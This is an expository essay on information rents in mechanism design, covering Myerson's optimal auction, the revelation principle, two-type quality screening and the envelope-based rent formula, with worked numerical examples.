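# Information rents in Myerson's optimal auction: why a seller must leave surplus to high-value buyers

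## The seller's problem: a buyer whose value is private

An information rent is the surplus a person keeps because he knows something about himself that the other party does not. In the standard case, a sale, a buyer knows what a painting is worth to him and the seller does not, so a buyer who would have paid 90 may well pay only 60. The economist Roger Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, worked out how much surplus a seller must leave to each kind of buyer, even if she can sell in any way she likes, and which way of selling earns her the most. His paper belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules for people who have private information and act in their own interest.

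### The model

A seller owns one object and faces one or more possible buyers. Each buyer has a value v for the object, which is the most he would pay for it. Economists call what a person privately knows about himself his type. Here a buyer's type is his v, and a high type is a buyer with a high value.

The seller cannot see a buyer's value v, but she knows the distribution F, where F(v) is the probability that the buyer's value is v or less, and its density f, which measures how concentrated the probability is around each value. William Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) compares this to a game in which each player draws a card from a deck whose composition everyone knows and looks at it without showing the others. Different buyers may have different distributions. Myerson assumes that every value in some finite range is possible and, for most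 of the paper, that one buyer's value gives no information about another's. *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions* (Bulow and Roberts, 1989), which restates Myerson's argument in terms of ordinary price theory, makes explicit that the distributions are also common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

One of Myerson's examples will recur. In it, the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so F(v) = v/100, and the object is worth nothing to the seller if she keeps it.

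A buyer's value is "private" here in the sense that it depends on his own taste. Myerson gives two reasons why a seller might not know what a buyer would pay for a painting. She may not know how much he enjoys looking at it, or he may have special information about whether it is an old master or a copy. In the second case, a buyer who heard that a rival had a low opinion of the painting might reasonably lower his own. Myerson allows for a limited form of this, but the main argument needs only the first reason, so we will assume that a buyer's value does not change when he learns someone else's.

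A buyer cares about two numbers: the probability Q that he receives the object, and the payment P that he expects to make. Myerson takes buyers to be risk-neutral, so that a buyer's utility is

vQ − P,

his value times his chance of getting the object, less what he expects to pay. A buyer with value 80 who has an even chance of the object and expects to pay 30 has utility 80 × 0.5 − 30 = 10. He is indifferent between that gamble and 10 in cash. The payment need not depend on winning, either. The seller is free to charge an entry fee, or to make losers pay.

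Welfare is the total surplus that the seller and buyers get from the sale. If the object is worthless to the seller and goes to a buyer with value v, welfare is v whatever the price, since the price only divides it. The first best is what the seller could achieve if she knew every buyer's type. She would sell to the buyer with the highest value and charge him all of it. Facing a single buyer from the 0-to-100 example, she would always sell, her revenue would average 50, and the buyer would keep nothing. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) uses this textbook "perfectly discriminating" monopolist, who quotes each customer a price just under the most he would pay, as its benchmark. The first best maximizes welfare because the object always goes to the person who values it most. Welfare falls when the seller doesn't know v. Myerson calculates that her best strategy against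 the same single buyer is then to refuse any offer below 50, which earns her 25 on average but leaves the object unsold whenever v is below 50.

### Why asking does not work

If the seller asks the buyer for his value and charges him that amount, the buyer has a reason to understate it. An honest buyer keeps v − v = 0, while a buyer who reports less and still gets the object keeps the difference between his value and his report. If there is only one buyer and the seller always sells, the buyer can understate his value without risking the object. As Myerson points out, he would never admit to more than an infinitesimal value, and the seller's revenue would be zero.

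When the highest bidder wins and pays his bid, competition limits how far a buyer bids below his value, but he still bids below it. Vickrey analyzed this auction for N buyers whose values are spread evenly over the same range starting at zero. In equilibrium, where each buyer's plan is his best reply to the plans of the others, each bids the fraction (N − 1)/N of his value. With two buyers, each bids half his value.

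A gentler pricing rule runs into the same trouble. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, his Nobel lecture, takes a seller whose value is 0 or 80 and a buyer whose value is 20 or 100, all equally likely, with each side ignorant of the other's. A mediator asks both for their values. If the buyer's exceeds the seller's she has them trade at the price halfway between. That sounds fair. Now take the buyer with value 100, and suppose the seller is honest. If the buyer is honest too, he pays 90 or 50 with equal probability and keeps 30 on average. If he claims a value of 20, he loses the sale whenever the seller's value is 80, but otherwise he buys at 10 and keeps 90, which averages 45. So he lies. (Myerson does the sum for the seller; the buyer's is its mirror image.)

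Vickrey had already met this problem on a larger scale. He imagined a state agency that wanted to set the competitive price for a commodity and so needed to know the traders' supply and demand curves. Traders who expected their reports to affect the price would understate their supply or demand. Vickrey found payments that made honest reporting each trader's best choice, but they required the agency to pay suppliers more than it collected from purchasers. He looked for ways to reduce this cost, but as far as he could see, each one either relied on outside knowledge of the right price or gave traders a reason to misreport again.

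### Mechanisms and their constraints

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the buyers' messages into an allocation and payments. A message can be anything, such as a sealed bid, a raised hand or silence. In a direct mechanism, each buyer reports a type, truthfully or not. Q(r) is the probability that a buyer who reports r receives the object, and P(r) is his expected payment, both averaged over the other buyers' honest reports. A buyer with true value v who reports r then has expected utility vQ(r) − P(r).

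Two conditions decide whether the seller can count on such a mechanism. The participation constraint is that no type does worse by taking part than by staying out. A buyer who stays out gets no object and pays nothing, so the condition is

vQ(v) − P(v) ≥ 0 for every v.

Incentive compatibility is the condition that no type gains by reporting another type:

vQ(v) − P(v) ≥ vQ(r) − P(r) for every v and every r.

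The quantity on the left of both lines is what an honest buyer of type v ends up with over and above his outside option. That is his information rent, U(v). (There is also a physical constraint. With one object to sell, the buyers' chances of getting it cannot add up to more than one.)

If the seller charges each buyer his reported value, then P(r) = rQ(r). A truthful buyer gets U(v) = 0 whatever his value, so every type is just willing to take part. But a buyer with value v who reports some lower r gets (v − r)Q(r), which is positive whenever the lower report still gives him a chance of the object. This rule therefore satisfies participation but not incentive compatibility.

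Leonid Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility in 1972. His version required honesty to be a buyer's best strategy whatever the other buyers did. Myerson requires only that honesty be best for each buyer when the others are also honest. This weaker condition allows more mechanisms, so if the seller cannot eliminate a rent under it, she cannot do so under Hurwicz's either.

### The revelation principle

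So far this covers only sellers who ask buyers for their types, and real sellers mostly do something else. Bulow and Roberts list several alternatives: a posted price, sealed bids where the winner pays his own bid or the second-highest, prices that rise or fall until someone buys, any of these with a minimum price or an entry fee, and the "all-pay" auction, in which everybody pays his bid but only the highest bidder gets the object. Myerson remarks that the problem looks unmanageable because there is no limit to the size or complexity of the games a seller might set up.

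The revelation principle states that for any equilibrium of any selling procedure, there is a direct mechanism in which every buyer reports their value honestly, and the seller and every buyer get the same expected utility as in that equilibrium.

To prove this, take any equilibrium of any procedure, and let m(v) be the message a buyer of type v sends in it. The seller can replace the procedure with a direct mechanism, in which she asks each buyer for his type and treats a report of r as the old rules treated the message m(r). A buyer of type v who reports honestly gets exactly what he got before. If he reports r instead, he gets what he would have got by sending m(r) under the old rules. He could have sent m(r) then but chose m(v), so he has no reason to report r. In Myerson's phrase, nobody can gain at an equilibrium by "lying to himself". Since every type does as well as before, every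 type that was willing to take part still is.

Vickrey's two bidders illustrate the construction. Their values lie between 0 and 100, and each bids half his value. In the direct copy, the seller asks for values, gives the object to whoever reports the higher one, and charges the winner half his report. Suppose a buyer with value 80 faces an honest rival. If he reports 80, he wins with probability 0.8 and pays 40, so his expected gain is 32. Reporting 60 would lower his price to 30 but also lower his chance of winning to 0.6, so his expected gain would be 30. Reporting 100 would guarantee that he wins, but at a price of 50, so his gain would again be 30. He reports his true value because the seller already halves his report, just as he would have halved his own bid.

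A mediator can reproduce the outcome of a procedure using honest reports even if people lie in the original. For example, the split-the-difference plan has an equilibrium in which the buyer always claims a value of 20 and the seller answers truthfully, so they trade at 10 whenever the seller's value is 0. A mediator can get the same result with honest reports by ignoring what the buyer says and proposing a price of 10 if the seller reports 0. In another equilibrium, a seller with value 0 and a buyer with value 100 each lie with probability 0.6. They fail to trade only if both lie, which happens with probability 0.36, so the mediator has them trade with probability 0.64 when they honestly report those values.

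Under the principle, the seller must still leave the buyer a rent for reporting truthfully. The buyer with value 80 expects to keep 32, the same amount he expected when he shaded his bid. In the copy, this rent comes from the seller's rules instead of the buyer's strategy, so it can be measured from the rules.

The seller can now solve her problem by choosing who gets the object and who pays what, as functions of the reported values, instead of searching through all imaginable games and working out how people would play each one. Her choice must satisfy participation and incentive compatibility, and she has only one object to sell. If values can take only finitely many levels, all of these conditions are linear and the search is a linear program, which can be solved by routine methods. She can also establish a limit on her revenue, because if no honest direct mechanism earns her more than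 a certain sum, then no selling procedure does, including those nobody has thought of yet. She need not run the direct mechanism itself. *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) explains that a researcher who has found the best direct mechanism can translate it back into a more realistic one. For example, the refusal to sell below 50 is an ordinary posted price.

The principle has two limits. First, it guarantees that honesty is an equilibrium, but the mechanism may have other equilibria that are worse for the seller. The committee credits Eric Maskin with the first general treatment, in 1977, of how to design mechanisms without bad equilibria. Second, the principle depends on the seller keeping her word. A seller who has promised to charge 40 when a buyer reports 80 will be tempted to charge 80, and a buyer who expects her to do so will not report 80. In Bulow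 and Roberts's statement of the principle, the seller commits to the rules before anyone reports.

### Where the paper came from

Vickrey had compared particular auctions with one another. According to Bulow and Roberts, Myerson went further by letting different buyers' values come from different distributions and by considering every possible way of selling the object.

Part of the groundwork came from the theory of taxation. Mirrlees (1971), in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, studied a government that knows the distribution of skill in the population and taxes income as the most reliable sign of a person's earning power. People choose how much to work in response to the tax, and Mirrlees treated each person's best choice as a constraint on the government. Mussa and Rosen, who noted the resemblance to tax theory, studied a monopolist in a similar position. She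 sells goods of different quality and knows the distribution of tastes, but cannot tell customers apart before they buy.

The prize committee traces the first version of the revelation principle to Allan Gibbard in 1973 and lists five independent extensions to the kind of equilibrium that auctions require, including Myerson's in 1979. Myerson wrote the auction paper while visiting a research centre in Bielefeld, on a problem that the economist Robert Wilson had suggested to him. He submitted it in January 1979, and it appeared in February 1981.

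Four months later, Riley and Samuelson (1981) published *Optimal Auctions*, which derives part of the result by an easier method. They assumed that all buyers' values come from the same distribution, and considered only auctions that treat bidders alike and give the object to the highest bidder. They say in a footnote that they learned of Myerson's paper after deriving their main proposition; they call his approach "much more technically demanding" and acknowledge that it covers a broader class of auctions. The committee judged that Riley and Samuelson, along with Milton Harris and Artur Raviv, reached some of the same conclusions, and that later work built on Myerson's methods.

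Vickrey and Mirrlees shared the 1996 Nobel prize in economics for their work on incentives under asymmetric information (HET Website). The 2007 prize went to Hurwicz, Maskin and Myerson "for having laid the foundations of mechanism design theory" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007).

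## Two types of buyer: why the high type cannot be charged his full value

The buyer's rent is easiest to compute when he can be only one of two types. It also helps to replace the single object with a good that comes in different qualities, as Mussa and Rosen did. Suppose an item of quality q costs the seller q²/2 to make, so that each improvement costs more than the one before. A buyer wants one item. His type θ is what each unit of quality is worth to him, and if he buys quality q at price t, his utility is

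θq − t.

This has the same form as vQ − P in the auction, with quality in place of the probability of receiving the object. The low type has θL = 3, the high type has θH = 4, and the two are equally likely. Ray (2012) notes in *Microeconomics 2* that the same model describes either a single buyer of unknown type or a large crowd in which half the buyers are of each type. All averages below are per buyer.

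If the seller could see each buyer's type, she would raise the quality of his item until the next unit of quality cost as much as it was worth to him. At quality q the next unit costs q, so the low type would get quality 3 and the high type quality 4. She would charge them their full values, 9 and 16, and earn a profit of 4.5 on the low type and 8 on the high type, or 6.25 on average.

Now suppose she can't see types and offers both items at those prices. The high type gets no surplus from quality 4 at 16, but quality 3 is worth 12 to him and sells for 9, which gives him a surplus of 3. So he buys quality 3, as does the low type, and her profit falls to 4.5.

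### Which constraints bind

By the revelation principle, the seller loses nothing by offering just one quality-price pair for each type, (qL, tL) and (qH, tH), chosen so that each type is willing to pick his own. That gives four constraints:

- the low type takes part: θL qL − tL ≥ 0
- the high type takes part: θH qH − tH ≥ 0
- the high type does not prefer the low type's item: θH qH − tH ≥ θH qL − tL
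- the low type does not prefer the high type's item: θL qL − tL ≥ θL qH − tH

A constraint binds if it holds with equality at the seller's optimum, so that it costs her money. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, recommend guessing which constraints bind, solving the problem with only those, and then checking the rest. Here we guess that the first and third bind.

The seller needs no separate condition to ensure that the high type participates. The high type can always buy the low type's item, which is worth more to him than to the low type and costs the same. If the low type is willing to buy that item, the high type would gain from it, and he does at least as well with the one intended for him.

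When the seller maximizes her revenue, the high type must be indifferent between his own item and the low type's. Otherwise she could raise tH a little and he would still choose his own item. The low type must also be indifferent between buying his item and buying nothing. If he kept some surplus, she could raise both prices by the same small amount without changing how either type compares the two items.

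We still have to check that the low type doesn't want to imitate the high type. Since the high type is indifferent between the two items, the difference in price must equal what the extra quality is worth to him, θH(qH − qL). The same extra quality is worth only θL(qH − qL) to the low type, so he won't pay for it. This argument holds only if qH is at least as large as qL, which we can check once we have the solution, and if the high type values every improvement in quality more than the low type does. Economists call this second condition the single-crossing property, because it means that the two types' indifference curves cross only once.

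The two binding constraints determine both prices. The low type pays his full value, tL = θL qL. If the high type bought that item he would keep θH qL − θL qL, so the seller must leave him at least that much on his own item, and she has no reason to leave him more. His information rent is therefore

(θH − θL) qL.

The quality of his own item, qH, doesn't appear in this expression. If the seller improves that item, she can charge him for the whole improvement. But improving the low type's item makes imitation more attractive, so she has to cut the high type's price. Laffont and Martimort derive the same formula for a supplier whose unit cost is either low or high. The low-cost supplier keeps the difference in unit costs multiplied by the quantity the principal would order from a high-cost supplier.

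### Rent against efficiency

The seller could keep the efficient qualities, 3 and 4, and lower the high type's price from 16 to 13 so that he is willing to choose honestly. This would leave him a rent of (4 − 3) × 3 = 3. She would then earn 5 on the high type and 4.5 on the low type, an average of 4.75. Average welfare would be at its maximum of 6.25, and the part the seller doesn't earn would go to the high type.

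But she can do better by making the low type's item worse. Suppose she cuts its quality from 3 to 2.9 and its price from 9 to 8.7. The low type still breaks even. She receives 0.3 less from him, but the item costs 0.295 less to make, so she loses only 0.005 on each low type. The high type's rent falls from 3 to 2.9, so she can charge him 0.1 more for the same item. With equal numbers of each type, she gains twenty times what she loses.

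The loss is so small because 3 was the efficient quality. At that point the last bit of quality was worth almost exactly what it cost, so leaving it out loses almost nothing. But each unit of quality removed saves a full θH − θL in rent. In calculus terms, the loss is second-order and the gain is first-order. Mussa and Rosen concluded that the monopolist always profits from degrading the low type's item at least a little.

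Further cuts cost more. When the low type's quality is qL, the next small cut destroys surplus at a rate of 3 − qL on each low type and saves rent at a rate of 1 on each high type. With equal numbers, the seller should stop when 3 − qL = 1, which is at quality 2. (Going on to 1.9 would lose her 0.105 on each low type and gain her 0.1 on each high type.) More generally, if a share p of buyers are high types,

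qL = θL − [p/(1 − p)] (θH − θL),

as long as this is positive.

So the best menu has quality 2 at a price of 6 and quality 4 at a price of 14. The high type keeps 2 whichever he buys. The low type breaks even on the cheaper item and would lose 2 on the better one, which confirms that his wish to imitate does not bind. The seller earns 4 on a low type and 6 on a high type, or 5 on average. Here is how this compares with her other options:

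| What the seller does | Low type buys | High type buys | High type's rent | Average profit | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees types and charges full value | 3 at 9 | 4 at 16 | 0 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Offers that menu without seeing types | 3 at 9 | 3 at 9 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Keeps efficient qualities, cuts the high price | 3 at 9 | 4 at 13 | 3 | 4.75 | 6.25 |
| Offers the best menu | 2 at 6 | 4 at 14 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
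| Sells to high types only | nothing | 4 at 16 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The best menu lowers welfare by 0.25 per buyer compared with keeping the efficient qualities, but it also lowers the average rent by 0.5, so the seller earns 0.25 more per buyer. Ray points out that such a menu can also take the form of a tariff. Here the seller would charge 3 per unit of quality up to 2 and 4 per unit after that, with tiny adjustments to break the buyers' ties.

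The seller has no reason to change the high type's quality from 4. The low type is not tempted to imitate the high type, so a cut would save no rent, and the seller would bear the whole loss of surplus. This result is known as "no distortion at the top". Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Monopoly with Incomplete Information*, prove a version for quantities and any finite number of types, in which every type except the highest buys less than the efficient amount.

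Although the high type's item is undistorted, he would do better under competition. If prices fell to cost, he would buy the same quality 4 for 8 and keep a surplus of 8 instead of 2. The low type would keep 4.5 instead of nothing. Mussa and Rosen show that the highest type always loses the most surplus to the monopolist, even though he is the only buyer whose quality she does not distort.

The French engineer Jules Dupuit, one of the forerunners in Laffont and Martimort's history of incentive theory, explained this logic in 1849. Some railway companies ran third-class carriages with no roof. Dupuit wrote that they did this to stop passengers who could pay the second-class fare from travelling third class, not to save the small cost of a roof or to hurt the poor.

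### Dropping the low type

The more high types there are, the more rent the seller saves by degrading the low type's item, and the fewer low types she loses money on. In the example, the formula becomes qL = 3 − p/(1 − p). When a quarter of buyers are high types, the low type gets quality 2⅔. At one half he gets 2, at two thirds he gets 1, and at three quarters or more he gets nothing. The seller then offers only quality 4 at a price of 16, and the high type gets no rent because he has no cheaper item to switch to.

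This is a large inefficiency, since a sale to a low type could have created a surplus of 4.5. The seller forgoes that sale because offering the low type even a very low-quality item would cost her more in rent to the high type than it would bring in.

The same cut-off applies to a single object that costs the seller nothing and is worth 3 or 4 to the buyer. If the seller charges 3, the buyer always accepts and the seller earns 3. If he charges 4, only the high type buys and he earns 4p on average, which is more than 3 when p exceeds three quarters. Myerson's seller excludes low types for the same reason when he refuses offers below 50.

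Jiang's lecture slides, *Module 3*, show that the distortion grows with both the gap between the types and the share of high types. If we keep equal odds and θL = 3 but raise θH, the low type's quality is 6 − θH, and he drops out when θH reaches 6. The rent rises from 2 when θH is 4 to 2.25 when θH is 4.5, then falls to zero when θH is 6.

Laffont and Martimort show that the seller always sells something to the low type, however rare he is, if the first small amount of the good is worth enormously more than it costs to make. A fixed cost per sale changes this. Suppose that in the example, at equal odds, every item costs an extra 2.5 to make. Selling quality 2 to a low type then earns the seller 1.5, but offering that item reduces what she earns from each high type by 2. She therefore drops it, even though an efficient sale to the low type would still create a surplus of 2.

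### How costs and outside options change the pattern

The result that the high type gets the efficient quality depends on each item having its own production cost. With software, once a developer has made the best version, copies and stripped-down versions cost next to nothing. Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, study a seller whose costs depend only on the best version she makes. Efficiency then requires everybody to get that version, and its quality should reflect what an improvement is worth to the average buyer. They find that a monopolist makes even her best version below this efficient quality.

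We can see why by changing the example so that the seller pays a one-time cost of q²/2 per buyer and can then copy or degrade the product for free. Buyers value a unit of quality at 3.5 on average, so the efficient quality is 3.5 for everyone. The seller does best by selling one version to everyone at the low type's value, 3q. Each extra unit of quality therefore raises her revenue by only 3 per buyer, so she stops at quality 3.

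In this variant the seller doesn't degrade anything, because selling a damaged version is unprofitable if it gives every buyer the same proportion of the full version's value, as McAfee shows in *Pricing Damaged Goods*. Quality 2 is worth half as much as quality 4 to both types, so in the original example the low-quality item is worth selling only because it is cheaper to make. With two types and no cost saving, selling a damaged version can be profitable only if the damage removes a larger share of the high type's value than of the low type's. If Dupuit was right that the roof cost very little, the companies' policy made sense only if sitting in the rain removed a larger share of the trip's value for richer passengers than for poorer ones.

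The other assumption is that both types get zero if they walk away. Suppose instead that the high type can get a surplus of w from another seller, while the low type still has no alternative. If w is below 2, nothing changes. If w is between 2 and 3, the seller has to leave the high type w anyway, so she can raise the low type's quality to w without giving the high type any more. If w is between 3 and 4, she can offer both efficient qualities and leave neither type more than his outside option, so the information rent disappears even though she still doesn't know anyone's type.

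When w is above 4, the low type's wish to imitate the high type matters. If w is 4.5, the seller has to offer quality 4 for 11.5 to keep the high type, but the low type would then want it too. She does best to raise the quality to 4.5, above the efficient level, and charge 13.5, so that the low type no longer gains by buying it. Laffont and Martimort use the term "countervailing incentives" for cases like this, in which a good outside option for the high type makes the low type want to imitate him.

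Cable television may show distortions in both directions. Crawford and Shum (2007), in *Monopoly Quality Degradation and Regulation in Cable Television*, calculated lower bounds on quality degradation that ranged from 11 to 45 percent of the quality on offer, with less degradation where local authorities oversaw the operators. Their calculation assumes Mussa and Rosen's model, so it measures the distortion if the theory is right but is only weak evidence for the theory. Crawford, Shcherbakov and Shum (2019), in *Quality Overprovision in Cable Television Markets*, found the opposite distortion in US markets between 1997 and 2006, with qualities 23 to 55 percent higher than socially optimal. They attribute this to competition from satellite companies at the high end of the market. We would expect a distortion in this direction if satellite gave the high types a good alternative. They estimate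 that the cable monopolists would have degraded quality without that competition.

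## The rent formula: how honesty fixes every type's surplus

With two types, the high type's rent was the gap between the types times the quality of the low type's item. With many types, each buyer can imitate any type below him, and most of those types earn rents of their own. Myerson's second lemma accounts for all these possible imitations. It gives every type's rent in any mechanism where honesty is an equilibrium, and it identifies which allocations are compatible with honesty.

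In the single-object auction, a buyer with value v who reports it honestly gets surplus U(v) = vQ(v) − P(v). Let a be the lowest possible value.

### The proof

Suppose a buyer with value v reports some other value s. He then has the same chance of the object as an honest buyer of type s and expects to pay the same amount. The only difference is that the object is worth v − s more to him, so he ends up with

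vQ(s) − P(s) = U(s) + (v − s)Q(s).

This step relies on the buyers' values being independent. If a buyer with value v tended to face rivals with different values than a buyer with value s did, the same report could give the two buyers different chances of winning and different payments.

Now let s be the lower of the two values. The higher type has no reason to imitate the lower one if

U(v) ≥ U(s) + (v − s)Q(s),

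and the lower type has no reason to imitate the higher one if

U(s) ≥ U(v) − (v − s)Q(v).

Put together, these say that

(v − s)Q(s) ≤ U(v) − U(s) ≤ (v − s)Q(v).

The gap between the higher type's surplus and the lower type's must be large enough that the higher type doesn't understate his value, but small enough that the lower type doesn't overstate his.

The first consequence is that Q(s) ≤ Q(v), since otherwise no number could lie between the two bounds. This means a buyer's chance of getting the object must not fall as his value rises. Suppose a seller wants to give the object to a buyer with value 40 for certain, and to a buyer with value 80 only half the time. The buyer with value 80 must then get at least 40 more surplus than the buyer with value 40, or he will claim that his value is 40. But if he gets over 20 more, the buyer with value 40 will claim that his value is 80, so no payments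 can keep both buyers honest.

The second consequence is the rent formula. Divide the range from a to v into equal steps, write down the double inequality for each step, and add them all up. The middle terms add up to U(v) − U(a), because everything in between cancels. The lower bounds add up to the step width times the sum of the Q's at the start of each step, and the upper bounds use the Q's at the end of each step instead. These two totals differ only by the step width times Q(v) − Q(a), which is never more than the step width itself. As the steps shrink, both totals therefore approach the area under Q, and the rent has nowhere else to go:

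U(v) = U(a) + ∫ₐᵛ Q(s) ds.

We can check this on Vickrey's two bidders, for whom Q(s) = s/100. For a bidder with value 80, steps of 20 place the rent between 24 and 40, and steps of 1 place it between 31.6 and 32.4. The area under Q from 0 to 80 is exactly 32, the rent we found earlier from his bidding strategy, but this time we didn't need to know how he bids. The formula also holds when Q jumps. With a posted price of 50, Q is 0 below 50 and 1 above it, so a buyer with value v above 50 gets a rent of v − 50.

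The lemma also has a converse. Take any Q that never falls as the value rises, choose some U(a) ≥ 0, and set the payments so that the rent formula holds:

P(v) = vQ(v) − U(a) − ∫ₐᵛ Q(s) ds.

Every type is willing to take part, because the rent starts at U(a) and never decreases. To check honesty, take two types s < v. The difference between their rents is the area under Q from s to v. Between those types, Q is at least Q(s) and at most Q(v), so the area lies between (v − s)Q(s) and (v − s)Q(v). Those are the two inequalities we started from. The seller can therefore choose any non-decreasing Q that is feasible with only one object, and the formula then determines what she charges.

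### What the formula measures

In Vickrey's auction, a bidder with value 80 could report 79. He would have the same 0.79 chance of getting the object as a bidder whose value is 79, and would expect to pay the same. Because the object is worth 1 more to him, he would earn 0.79 more on average, so the seller has to leave him at least that much more than the bidder with value 79 gets. That bidder already earns a rent because he could report 78, and the same reasoning continues down to the lowest value. Each type's rent is the sum of these small advantages, and the size of each one depends on how likely the lower type is to get the object.

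A buyer's own chance of winning does not affect his rent, just as the quality of the high type's item did not affect his rent in the two-type case. If the seller raises the chance of winning by 0.1 for every type between 30 and 31, she adds 0.1 to the rent of every type above 31 and almost nothing to the rent of the types between 30 and 31. A buyer's virtual value is his value minus the cost of this extra rent to higher types.

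### Revenue equivalence

The payment formula depends only on Q and U(a). So if two selling procedures give every type the same chance of winning the object and leave the lowest type the same surplus, each type expects to pay the same amount in both, and the seller expects the same revenue. Myerson states this as a corollary, now known as the revenue equivalence theorem, and notes that Vickrey's earlier comparisons of particular auctions follow from it.

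The same bidder with value 80 could enter any of three auctions in which the higher-value bidder always wins and a bidder with value 0 gets nothing.

| Auction | What he pays | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Winner pays his own bid | 40, with probability 0.8 | 32 |
| Winner pays the second-highest bid | 40 on average when he wins, with probability 0.8 | 32 |
| Everyone pays his own bid | 32, win or lose | 32 |

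In each case the seller's expected revenue from the two bidders is 33⅓. The bidders adjust their bids to the pricing rule, which cancels out its effect on average. For example, if both bidders have to pay their bids, even the loser, a bidder with value 80 bids 32 instead of 40.

Under the theorem, auctions can still raise different revenue if they allocate the object differently. A minimum price changes Q because the object goes unsold when all the values are low. When the buyers' values come from different distributions, the highest bidder in a pay-your-bid auction may not have the highest value, so its revenue can differ from a second-price auction's.

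### The envelope theorem

The rent formula is a case of a general result about optimization. Suppose a person of type t chooses an action x to maximize a payoff f(x, t). Let X(t) be his best choice and V(t) the payoff he gets from it. The envelope formula is

V(t) = V(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f₂(X(s), s) ds,

where f₂ is the rate at which the payoff changes with the type when the action stays the same. In the auction the action is a report r and the payoff is vQ(r) − P(r), so this rate is Q(r), or Q(v) when the buyer is honest.

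In the textbook argument for the formula, a change in type changes the payoff from the current action and may also lead the person to choose a different action. The second effect is zero to first order because a small change from the best action has almost no effect on the payoff. This argument requires the payoff to be differentiable in the action, which it often isn't in mechanism design. With a posted price of 50, for example, the outcome jumps from no sale to a sale when the report passes 50.

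Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, removed this requirement. They showed that the formula for the slope of V holds wherever V has a slope, even if the set of actions has no structure, and they gave conditions under which V is the integral of its slope. One sufficient condition is that f₂ exists and stays within fixed limits for every action and type. In an auction, f₂ is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1. The rent formula therefore extends well beyond the sale of a single object. For instance, if quality q is worth θ√q to a buyer of type θ, his rent grows with θ at the rate √q.

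Satisfying the envelope formula does not guarantee that honesty is optimal. Suppose a seller gives the object to a buyer with value v with probability 1 − v/100, so higher types are less likely to get it, and sets payments to satisfy the rent formula. She then has to pay the buyer v²/200. A buyer with value 50 gets a surplus of 37.5 by telling the truth. He could get 50 by reporting 0 and receiving the object for free, or by reporting 100 and receiving 50 in cash. Small lies barely change his surplus because it is at its minimum when he tells the truth.

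In *The Converse Envelope Theorem*, Sinander (2022) proved that the envelope formula is equivalent to two conditions together: V is the integral of its slope, and an "outer first-order condition" holds. The outer condition says that if every type in any given range switches to the action meant for a slightly higher type, the total effect on their payoffs is zero to first order. The formula therefore rules out only first-order gains from small lies. To rule out gains from large lies as well, Sinander adds a version of the single-crossing property.

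This allowed him to extend the converse half of Myerson's lemma to outcomes that are not numbers and to buyers whose utility is not linear in money. He applies the result to a seller of information. One signal is more informative than another if it is at least as useful for every decision anyone might face, and many pairs of signals can't be ranked this way. Sinander shows that the seller can find prices for any menu that gives higher types more informative signals. She can sometimes also find prices for a menu in which two types get signals that can't be ranked, but those two buyers would gain by sharing what they learned.

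### When the seller must leave a rent

If type s gets the object with probability Q(s) > 0, the seller must leave every higher type v a surplus of at least (v − s)Q(s) under any selling procedure. A buyer's rent can therefore be zero only if no lower type ever gets the object. When values fill a continuous range, a seller who leaves no rent to any type can sell only to the highest type, who turns up with probability zero.

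The rent depends on the lowest type the seller serves, so it can be small compared with the value of the object. If values run from 60 to 100 with an average of 80, a seller who charges 60 always sells, and the buyer keeps 20 on average.

With finitely many types, the argument changes in two ways. First, the top type has positive probability, so the seller can make sales without leaving a rent, as when she sold only to high types at 16 in the two-type example. Second, the steps between types can no longer shrink to zero, so honesty gives a range for each rent instead of an exact value. In the best two-type menu, the low type bought quality 2 for 6 and the high type bought quality 4 for 14. Any price between 12 and 14 for quality 4 would have kept both types honest and left the high type a rent between 2 and 4. The seller prefers to charge 14, so the high type's rent is 2.

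Gaps in the range of values have the same effect. Suppose a buyer's value is either between 0 and 10 or between 90 and 100. A price of 11 and a price of 90 sell to the same people but raise very different amounts of money, so revenue equivalence fails. *Tropical Geometry and Mechanism Design* (2016) gives the general condition for revenue equivalence, which is that the upper and lower bounds on the payments compatible with honesty are equal.

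*Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) shows how a seller can profit from a gap in the set of possible bidder types. In its example, an auctioneer wants to allocate two items, A and B, efficiently. She knows that one bidder wants either A or B but not both, and that he values the one he wants at 4 or more. He actually values A at 5, while one rival values B at 3 and another values A at 1. The pricing rule that is optimal when there are no gaps charges him 2, but the auctioneer can charge him 4 for whichever item he wins. He will still buy, and he won't lie about which item he wants, because the other is worthless to him.

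### Buyers who can lie in only one direction

Each of the two inequalities in the proof rules out a different lie, and in some settings only one of these lies is possible. Krähmer and Strausz (2024), in *Unidirectional Incentive Compatibility*, give the example of a buyer who overstates what he can pay and is found out when he doesn't have the money. Their model is about a supplier with private costs, so their high type is the one with low costs, but the results carry over to a buyer with private values.

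In the first case, a buyer can understate his value but not overstate it. This removes the upper bound on the rent and the requirement that Q never falls. The seller from the earlier example can now sell the object to the buyer with value 40 for certain at a price of 40, and give the buyer with value 80 a free half chance of it. The buyer with value 80 has an expected surplus of 40 whether he tells the truth or claims a value of 40, so he has no reason to lie. The buyer with value 40 would gain by claiming a value of 80 but can't.

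Krähmer and Strausz find that this freedom doesn't change the best contract in the standard case, where the seller doesn't care about the buyer's type for its own sake and every type has the same outside option. They show that a type's rent must be at least the area under the "monotone envelope" of Q, which at each value s is the highest chance that any type up to s receives. Giving the buyer with value 80 a smaller chance than the buyer with value 40 therefore saves no rent, and it wastes some of the surplus from the sale.

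Their result is for a single agent. *On the sufficiency of unidirectional incentive compatibility in auctions* (Yoon, 2026) proves a counterpart for any number of bidders with finitely many possible values. It shows that the seller's maximum revenue would be no higher even if the bidders could never overbid. John Moore had shown this for one buyer in 1984 but left the case of several buyers open, because giving one bidder a better chance of the object can mean giving another a worse chance.

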